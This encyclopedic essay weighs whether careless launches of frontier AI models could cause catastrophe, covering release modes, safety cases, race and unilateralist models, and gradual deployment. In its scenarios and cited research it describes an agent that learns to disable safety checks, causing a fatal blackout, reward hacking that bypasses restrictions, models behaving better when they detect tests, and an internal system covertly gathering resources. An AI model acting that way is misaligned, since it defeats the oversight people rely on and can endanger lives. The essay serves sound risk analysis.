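# Careless launches of AI systems as a source of catastrophic risk

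## What a careless launch is and how it could end in catastrophe

A careless launch puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use without the testing or safeguards that its possible harms call for. The main concern is frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. One such model can write software, answer expert questions in biology and operate a computer. Informed people disagree about whether launching a frontier model carelessly could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting damage to a whole society. No AI system has yet caused one, so all sides rely on indirect evidence.

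The disagreement extends to employees of the companies that build the models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources for the view that AI is gaining power much faster than people are gaining control over it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees at the two companies thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The article also links unreleased models to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such fears about safety a distraction, though he also said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

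These people are looking at much the same events, but they disagree about what would have to go wrong for a launch to end in disaster, and how likely each of those failures is.

### How a model reaches the world

A model can go into use in several ways, often one after another, and a public website with an announcement is only one of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four situations matter most for safety.

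A developer's own staff usually use a new AI system before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This goes beyond testing, because staff may use the model to write the company's code or do its research. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers later receive. Outsiders rarely see any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with external release, where public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix the problems that users notice.

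The developer may next offer limited access to chosen customers or testers. In a gradual deployment, the developer starts here and widens access or permissions in steps, reviewing the results of each. A public service lets anyone with an account use the model, through a website or an interface that lets customers' software call the model. The model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the safeguards for every user at once, close accounts or switch the service off.

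A developer who releases a model with open weights gives up those powers. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and publishing them lets other people run the model on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model by training it further, and that nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, which hinders casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. Open weights also have large benefits, because they let researchers and poorer institutions study and adapt models that they could never afford to train.

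The risk of a launch depends as much on what the model can operate as on who can use it. A model that only answers questions does harm through the people who act on its answers, while an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, can act directly. A developer can make a launch riskier without adding users by letting the same model send payments or install software.

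### Testing, safety frameworks and safety cases

Pre-release testing consists of evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Benchmarks are like exams, with a fixed set of tasks and a score. Dangerous-capability evaluations check for a particular harmful skill, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another only, say, an internet connection, then compare how well each group does a task to measure what the model adds.

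In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries, looking for ways around the model's refusals and adapting their attacks to what they find. The results depend heavily on who the testers are, how many attempts they get and which tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This evaluation awareness may lead a model to behave better in tests than in real use.

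A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Most rules take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add specified protections before release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The prescribed responses differ. In the version of Meta's framework they summarise, the company will not release a model if the risk is "high" and will stop developing it if the risk is "critical".

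A safety case concerns one system in one setting. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and the method goes back to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965 according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their illustrative example runs as follows:

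- The objective is that the system should have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
- The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after launch.
- The scope covers a monitored online service, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin.

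The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. This demands more of the developer than following a framework does. A company can show that its model scored below the framework's threshold, but in a safety case it must also explain why a model below that threshold is safe to release. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

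All of this is supposed to inform the decision about whether and how to release the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different release strategies, so a worrying result might lead to narrower access instead of cancellation. The developer usually makes this decision alone. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

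### What makes a launch careless

A developer can be careless by not testing for a serious danger at all. For example, a developer might test a model only as a chatbot and then launch it as an agent with powers nobody examined.

A company can also test a system under conditions that hide its harmful effects. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies, gives a fictional example. A company tries out an advice chatbot for six months, and users report that it helps them. The company then releases a version for anyone to download, and over half of people in their twenties come to use it. The chatbot often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. This advice had little effect in the trial because the company had recruited people individually. After the release, whole groups of friends hear the same advice, encourage one another, and leave their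 jobs and colleges together.

A developer may also get a bad test result and launch anyway. *TASRA* also covers this case, as "willful indifference", where employees see the harm but the company is earning too much to change course. Preventing such a launch would take someone with the authority to stop it and a reason to do so, rather than better tests.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Whether that was careless depends on how well the safeguards work, which is uncertain. A bad outcome also does not prove carelessness, because a developer may take every precaution that the possible harm warranted and still miss something.

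Carelessness can lead to accidents and misuse. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recount one at OpenAI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Researchers cleaning up their code reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, and a model that was supposed to learn to write helpful text learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses the system to cause. The developer does not intend this harm, but may have left the safeguards too weak to prevent it.

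Most harm of either kind is ordinary in scale, however serious for the victims, such as a fraud, a leaked database or bad medical advice. Buhl and colleagues suggest a threshold for catastrophe of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political order. Legislation can use a far lower threshold. Tom's Hardware reports that a bill proposed by Anthropic would apply from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Human extinction is the extreme case, with roughly a hundred thousand times as many deaths as Buhl and colleagues' threshold. Arguing that a launch could cause extinction therefore takes more than showing that it could kill 50,000 people.

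### The chain from launch to catastrophe

For a careless launch to end in catastrophe, six things have to be true together:

1. The system can do great harm, through what it knows or what it can operate.
2. A flaw in the system, or a person using it, turns that ability to harmful ends.
3. Testers miss the danger, or managers overrule them.
4. The launch gives the system the access it needs, whether to users, tools or other people's computers.
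5. The harm spreads faster than people can correct it.
6. The harm reaches catastrophic scale.

If any step in this chain does not happen, the launch leads to ordinary harm, a near miss (a failure that could have caused much more harm than it did), or nothing.

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. Modest disagreements about each link can therefore produce a large disagreement about the whole. Giving each of the six links a chance of one half yields 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, while giving each 90% yields about 53%. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic; nobody has measured the links.) The number of launches matters as well. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per launch would add up to about 9.5% over a hundred independent launches. The links also can't be estimated in isolation, because a company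 in a hurry may both cut its testing short and hand out access too fast.

Suppose a developer has built an agent that maintains software for power grids, waterworks and hospitals. A rival is about to launch something similar. The developer tests its agent for two weeks and puts it on sale. Within a month, hundreds of utilities let it install changes without a person's approval.

In the accident, the agent has learned to switch off any safety check that keeps it from finishing a job, because its training rewarded finished jobs. (Business Today describes the real problem behind this, which is that models that learn by trial and reward can find ways to manipulate the reward, including by bypassing safety restrictions.) The testers missed the flaw because they set short jobs in which the checks never got in the way. The jobs in real use are long. Over several weeks the agent disables the same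 protection at one utility after another, and nobody notices because everything still runs. Then a cold spell strains the grids, and a fault that the protection would have contained spreads across several countries. The developer withdraws the agent within the hour, but the power stations stay down, and engineers need weeks to repair the damaged equipment. Without heating, clean water or working hospitals, tens of thousands of people die.

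In the misuse version, the launch is the same but the agent doesn't have the flaw. This time the red team finds that the agent will help with an attack if a user passes it off as maintenance work. The managers read the finding, judge that few people will try this and keep to the launch date. A violent group then opens an account through a front company and uses the agent's skill with utility software to attack many grids at once. The developer's monitoring staff spot the account and close it, but the equipment is already damaged and the deaths follow as before. If the developer had published the weights, it could not have cut off the group's access.

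Small changes to either scenario could prevent a catastrophe. The utilities might insist on approving each change, or keep manual controls that work without the agent. The developer might start with three customers and notice in the first month's logs that the checks had been disabled. The blackout might last two days instead of several weeks, which would be a serious accident but probably not a catastrophe.

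### Where the three positions part

Those who see careless launches as a real source of catastrophic risk think that each step leading to catastrophe could happen. They emphasise the missed or overruled warning and the access that follows, because competition rewards speed and many organisations can each decide to launch on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the least cautious group may decide for everyone, because a single team that thinks the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risks can publish it, and the others cannot undo that.

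People who expect caution and gradual deployment to keep the risk small dispute those links, and also the claim that harm would spread faster than people could correct it. Developers with a reputation to lose have reasons to listen to their testers, and Huang adds that they would face enormous civil and criminal liability for damage. If developers widen access in steps, the first failures should happen while the system has few users and permissions, when people can still fix them. Some also doubt that current systems can do enough harm to cause a catastrophe. They could cite Bengio and colleagues, who judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for one kind of accident, in which AI escapes human control altogether, though their evidence ended in December 2025.

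The remaining position is that a system could do great harm without carelessness or a public launch. Careful testers may also miss the danger, especially if the model recognises tests. A model may get the access it needs to do harm when its developer deploys it internally, long before any customer sees it. Stix and colleagues describe a system that gains resources and covertly pursues goals its developers never intended while they use it to automate their own research. Thieves could also take the weights of a model that its developer had decided not to release. According to Business Today, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

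## The case that careless launches are a real source of catastrophic risk

People who hold this view expect AI companies to make ordinary mistakes with a technology that nobody fully understands, and to make more of them when a rival is close behind. They don't assume that anyone at these companies is malicious or unusually reckless.

### Accidents inside capable organisations

Hendrycks and colleagues start from disasters that struck skilled organisations under little competitive pressure, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl. They think AI developers are worse placed to prevent accidents than the people who ran those programmes. Engineers know the physics of a reactor and can test its parts under extreme stress, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a large neural network produces its answers. AI developers also work to looser standards than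 the nuclear industry does. New abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so a developer may misjudge what its system can do.

Their example of an AI accident is the OpenAI training run in which a coding error reversed the reward. The researchers' own account, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), shows how several small things combined. They were training a language model to continue a piece of text in a way that people would rate highly. One part of the training signal rewarded high ratings, and another penalised text that strayed too far from natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was a model that wrote fluently while aiming for the worst ratings it could get. The team had told its human raters to give very low marks to sexually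 explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. (Hendrycks and colleagues call the output hate-filled, which goes beyond the original account of negative and sexual text.)

This was a research model in training, and its output was so bad that anyone who looked would have noticed. The case is still instructive because the rule against explicit text ended up steering the model toward writing it, and no rater had a way to stop the run. The researchers suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

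Bad data could have a similar effect. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human raters. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a leading reward model on 1,000 examples of harmful preferences from a single subject area. Its preferences then reversed in seven other areas. The researchers did this deliberately, and a company might well catch such a reversal before launch. But 1,000 examples is a small batch by industry standards, and a contractor could mislabel that many by accident.

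A system can also perform extremely well and still have a serious flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues cite KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than most people. Researchers found a weakness in it that let amateurs beat it consistently.

Most early recorded AI failures look like accidents too. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. That count predates today's models and includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so it is weak evidence of how people would misuse a much more capable system.

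### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* offers a general explanation of such failures in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways nobody has fully foreseen. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving operators little time to step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that operators can't understand while it is happening. He called such accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, so better staff would not eliminate them.

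The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows what he meant. A maintenance tag covered some indicator lights, and the operators did not notice that an important valve was closed. Conflicting readings from two pressure gauges confused them further. The tag and the gauges were both there to help people run the plant safely.

Williams and Yampolskiy argue that adding AI to a system makes it harder for operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. They give the example of a much simpler kind of automation, the adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings while it runs a machine. Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s found that some of these controllers worked smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to swing back and forth, and then settled down again. During the calm periods, the controller received too little information to keep its settings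 accurate, and the settings drifted. The problem appeared only when the controller was running real equipment, so its designers had no way to predict it.

A widely used AI agent could add coupling as well as complexity. If hundreds of companies install the same agent, every copy has the same flaws, so systems that used to fail separately can fail together.

Perrow thought that large organisations could not solve this problem through management. Giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling between parts of the organisation but adds complexity, while centralising decisions reduces complexity but tightens the coupling.

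Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations disagreed, pointing to aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had run for long periods without a major accident. Karl Weick, one of these researchers, found that such organisations put safety first, keep backups for important equipment and train constantly, often in simulators. They also get round Perrow's dilemma. People on the spot make the decisions, but they share the same goals and habits of vigilance, so their actions remain coordinated. Hendrycks and colleagues add that these organisations study their near misses, encourage staff to report mistakes and allow only limited learning by trial and error. That limit conflicts with the AI industry's habit of releasing software and fixing it afterwards.

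Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by bringing in time. An accident that is inevitable in the long run may not happen during the system's working life, in which case its inevitability hardly matters. The practical question is how far an organisation lets its standards slip. A good safety record makes people complacent. Staff find quicker ways to work than the written procedure, and when nothing bad happens, these become normal, a process called practical drift. When something unusual then requires everyone to follow the procedure in close coordination, they no longer can.

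Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story about drift at an AI company. The chief risk officer warns that the next model may help hackers, but the other executives outvote her and the company releases it. A hacker then uses it to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that trick and plans a larger model. When the risk officer objects again, the chief executive replies that she said the same last time and it turned out fine. She resigns, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The company treats each launch without a disaster as proof that the warning was wrong, though the company may just have been lucky.

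The case against careless launches relies on parts of both theories. The research on reliable organisations gives some reason to think that care can prevent accidents in such systems. If it could not, carelessness would be the wrong thing to blame. Perrow's theory explains why an AI developer may need much more care than an ordinary software company. Neither theory specifies how much is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even the best practices of reliable organisations are not a complete solution, because AI brings risks that those organisations never faced.

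### What the developer failed to foresee, and what it accepted

Carelessness takes different forms, and *TASRA* separates harms by what the developer knew. Some harms are bigger than the developer expected. One of the paper's fictional examples is the advice chatbot that persuaded whole groups of friends to quit their jobs. In another, a social media company generates a large collection of hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks. People who want to stir up hatred then use its arguments, which are more inventive than their own.

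An AI system's good behaviour can become harmful simply because more people use the system. A chatbot might give one person a pleasant walk by persuading them to spend a lunch break in Central Park, but if it persuades a million people to go at once, the park is unbearable. A trial with a few hundred users would not reveal this problem.

Other harms are worse than expected, in that the developer wanted a large effect and got a bad one. *TASRA* imagines an email assistant that suggests replies and explains them. The company trains it on how often users accept its suggestions. Users accept more suggestions when they are nervous about offending someone, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Years pass before anyone notices that people have become more anxious and less trusting. In a more serious version, governments use a similar system to negotiate treaties. It keeps settling small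 disputes in ways that satisfy the officials involved, while the treaties grow so complicated that the governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars gradually become more frequent. Both companies measured how much people used the product and assumed that this showed how much it helped them, so more tests of the same kind would have given the same reassuring results.

A developer may also knowingly accept a harm, which *TASRA* calls "willful indifference". In its example, a company discovers through automated experiments that it can gain users by causing them problems that only its own products solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit, but the audit finds no conclusive evidence because nobody can interpret the system, and the company carries on. The company that made the email assistant could have fixed it by asking users how they felt, but in this case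 employees had already raised the problem.

These stories are invented, so they show how things could go wrong but not how often they will. There are also harms for which no single developer is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Even if each company had tested its own program carefully, the crash could still have happened.

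### Why competition might make everyone less careful

A company has a reason to accept a known risk if a rival will gain from its delay. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who announced at the launch of the company's AI search engine in February 2023 that a race had begun. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. In an internal email, another Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even companies that want to be careful will rush too, because they lose business to faster rivals if they take their time.

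Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum called *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race.
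- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team therefore gains one point by dropping every precaution. The most skilled team will usually win the race if *μ* is 10, and the most reckless team usually will if *μ* is 0.1.

A team's behavior also depends on its hostility toward the other teams, *e*. It values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

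Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has raised the chance of disaster by *ε* for nothing. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting their precautions until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

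*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at total safety if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams at full hostility and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

The formula shows that more teams and more hostility make a disaster likelier, while a larger role for skill makes it less likely. The effect of information is more surprising. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut their precautions to make up for it, and the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team watches the runner-up. When its lead is *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a comfortable leader is careful and a leader with a rival just behind takes hardly any precautions. When *μ* is 2, the formulas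 give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Some of the other patterns have exceptions. If hostility is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is less likely to come first.

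The percentages aren't forecasts, and several of the model's assumptions raise them. One is that there is a single race with a single prize. Today's leading developers all sell AI systems at the same time, and a company that launches a month late loses some customers but stays in business. The assumption is more realistic if a company believes that whoever first reaches a certain level of AI will stay ahead for good.

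Full hostility is also implausible for companies, since their executives would presumably rather see a rival succeed than live through a disaster. It is more plausible for states. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10% chance of human extinction because they expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back.

The model also treats precautions only as a disadvantage. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. This is surely right about faults that customers run into every day, since a company can't sell a coding assistant that keeps deleting files. It is less convincing about a flaw that causes harm only once in several years but then kills thousands of people, because the product would sell well until then. Another suggestion in the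 discussion was to add a government regulator to the model, which originally leaves out regulators, lawsuits and fines.

Finally, total safety in the model guarantees success and a complete lack of precautions guarantees disaster. In practice, careful developers can still cause a disaster, and careless ones can avoid it. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, so it describes only harms that developers knowingly accept.

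The basic mechanism doesn't depend on most of these details. If teams care about winning and skimping on safety helps them win, each will take more risk than it would alone, and all of them could gain from an agreement to stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging some of them, and steering research towards methods in which taking risks gives a team little advantage. Finding out whether developers really do shorten their tests under pressure requires evidence that a model like this can't supply.

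### One mistaken developer may be enough

Harmful launches could happen even if no developer were selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom could take a certain action alone. If the action would do more harm than good, most of them will probably see this and hold back. But the person who most overestimates its benefits may go ahead, and the others' restraint won't prevent the harm. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

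The same could happen when several developers have similar models and each must decide whether to publish the weights. Suppose that publication would be harmful, and that each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. Each gets it right with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all *n* of them get it right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is

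1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each developer is right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.05) and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty.

These figures depend heavily on the word "independent". Developers who rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, and developers who share their test results may make fewer of them. With invented numbers for each situation, the chance of at least one wrongful release changes as follows:

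| Situation | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each is wrong 5% of the time, independently | 23% | 64% |
| Half the time all share one judgement; otherwise as above | 14% | 35% |
| All always share one judgement, which is wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Shared results cut each developer's error rate to 1%, still independent | 5% | 18% |

Real developers' judgements are probably somewhere between independent and identical, since they read much of the same research and use many of the same tests. Among twenty developers who are each wrong 5% of the time, the average number of wrongful releases is one, however closely their judgements agree. If they always agree, then 95% of the time nobody releases the model and 5% of the time all twenty do, with no dissenter left to warn the public. That is still better than independent judgement if one published copy does all the damage,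 but it may not be if the damage grows with each faulty system in use.

Sharing information doesn't always settle an argument either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and that the facts may be too dangerous to share. The group could vote instead. If three of five independent developers had to approve a release, the chance of a wrongful one would drop from 23% to about 0.1%. Giving each developer a veto would cause the opposite problem, because one over-cautious developer could block a useful system. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. Its more practical proposal is to defer to existing laws and institutions that prevent one person from deciding for everyone.

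Some people think the curse is weaker than it looks, because it affects only those who act on their first impression. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, describes how a more thoughtful person would reason. My decision matters only if everyone else holds back. If they do, they probably saw something I missed, so I should trust my own impression less. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point and calculate how cautious a person should be. In their example, where a typical error in judging the action's value is 1, each of two people should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

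In the post's example, fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and someone with a favourable impression should act on it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that a harmful action goes ahead from 99% to about 43%, but creates a chance of about 18% that nobody takes a good action. Thoughtful people therefore still make plenty of mistakes, but adding more of them to the group no longer makes a harmful action almost certain.

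The post mentions evidence that companies can reason like this. In auctions the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, and a study of US federal auctions found that firms allowed for this impressively well. But a company that overbids loses its own money. If a developer wrongly releases a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to learn the same caution.

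Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that existing institutions usually keep the problem under control. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. That fits the present situation fairly well, since there are few further checks between a developer's decision to release a model and its release to the public.

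According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their advice to conform. People who acted alone against the majority have sometimes done a great deal of good. The argument is therefore much stronger for irreversible releases that could do enormous harm than for unpopular decisions in general.

### From a wrongful launch to a catastrophe

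The 64% figure is the chance of a wrongful release, and none of this shows that any one such release would be catastrophic. If one wrongful release in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the twenty independent developers would have about a 0.1% chance of causing one. If one in ten did, they would have nearly a 10% chance. The arguments about organisations, races and optimists don't establish which of these figures is closer to the truth.

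In the race model, failure means disaster by assumption. The unilateralist's curse applies to any action that does more harm than good, and Bostrom and colleagues include the example of a player who spoils a surprise party for the team's coach. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not that they will be enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves advise organisations to focus on stopping accidents from becoming catastrophes, which would be pointless if every accident became one.

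People who hold this view can reply that one exception is enough to make their case. If developers keep launching more capable systems under the same pressures, the harm a single mistake could do will grow even if mistakes become no more common. But people who expect caution to work can accept nearly all of this argument and still think developers will catch mistakes while the damage is small.

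## The case that caution and gradual deployment keep the risk small

People who expect caution to work point to how engineers normally behave. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that stories of AI catastrophe are self-refuting. The stories require people "so gifted that they can design an omniscient and omnipotent AI" to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and they require a machine that can work out how to rewire brains to misunderstand a simple instruction. Pinker thinks that weighing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to add them.

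He also points to how societies have handled earlier machines. At the start of the twentieth century, Western countries tolerated very high rates of death at work, at home and on the roads. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign products, and death rates have since fallen more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker finds it strange to predict that these same societies will suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. Even a hostile AI would need people to build its chips and supply its power. Scientific American quotes a similar remark by Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

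Part of Pinker's argument is now out of date. He was describing AI systems that could do only narrow, well-defined tasks, and he noted that none had moved toward taking over its laboratory. Frontier models can now do far more, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without permission.

The objection is also strongest against an extreme story in which someone gives complete control to an untested system. In the power grid scenario, the developer does test its agent, but only for two weeks and on the wrong kind of job. Hundreds of utilities each give the agent a little control, and none of them has to be an idiot to do so. The fall in accidental deaths is good evidence that societies learn from accidents common enough to produce statistics, but it is weaker evidence about a disaster that has never happened before.

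### Slow adoption where the stakes are high

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a case that depends less on the wisdom of developers. They argue that AI resembles electricity and the internet in how it spreads and in how people can control it, and that policy should treat it accordingly. They count all three as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

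Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion happens as people adopt the products and change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it will be useful. Diffusion is even slower, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag decades behind technical ability wherever mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulations limit how quickly people can change what they do.

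A developer can launch an agent in a day, but only the people who run a power grid can connect the agent to it. Those operators can limit what the agent may change, require a person's approval, keep logs and practise working without it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect safety to come largely from the institutions that use AI. To prevent misuse, they would likewise rely more on email filters and other defences around the victim, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Even if a developer launches a system carelessly, other people with their own reasons to be careful can still prevent harm.

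One of their examples is a tool that the health-records software company Epic developed to warn hospitals that a patient was getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases at one hospital system and raised many false alarms. This supports the point about models and products. But hundreds of American hospitals had installed the tool by then, so high stakes had not slowed its adoption very much.

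Their view supports a policy of resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens summarises their warning that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she argues that the effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

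Slow adoption protects people best where somebody controls access. A hospital's purchasing committee has no say over whether a criminal opens an account. Software companies also adopt new tools much faster than the hospitals that run their software, so a hospital that bans AI agents may still depend on code that an agent wrote last month.

### Why a company would choose to be careful

Developers also have commercial reasons to take care, including the threat of liability. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. He mentions it as a warning about discouraging innovation, but it also shows that the threat of lawsuits can change what companies do even before liability is certain. AI developers now face that threat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that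 California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

A single bad accident can also ruin a product. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business about a year later, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept expanding.

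Large customers also question the products they buy. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes that the software industry used to call a product "enterprise grade" once people had tested and hardened it enough for a big organisation to rely on it. The article proposes the same process for AI models. Research would continue at full speed and only the release of new models would slow, much as drug companies can develop dangerous compounds but have to test a drug before pharmacies sell it.

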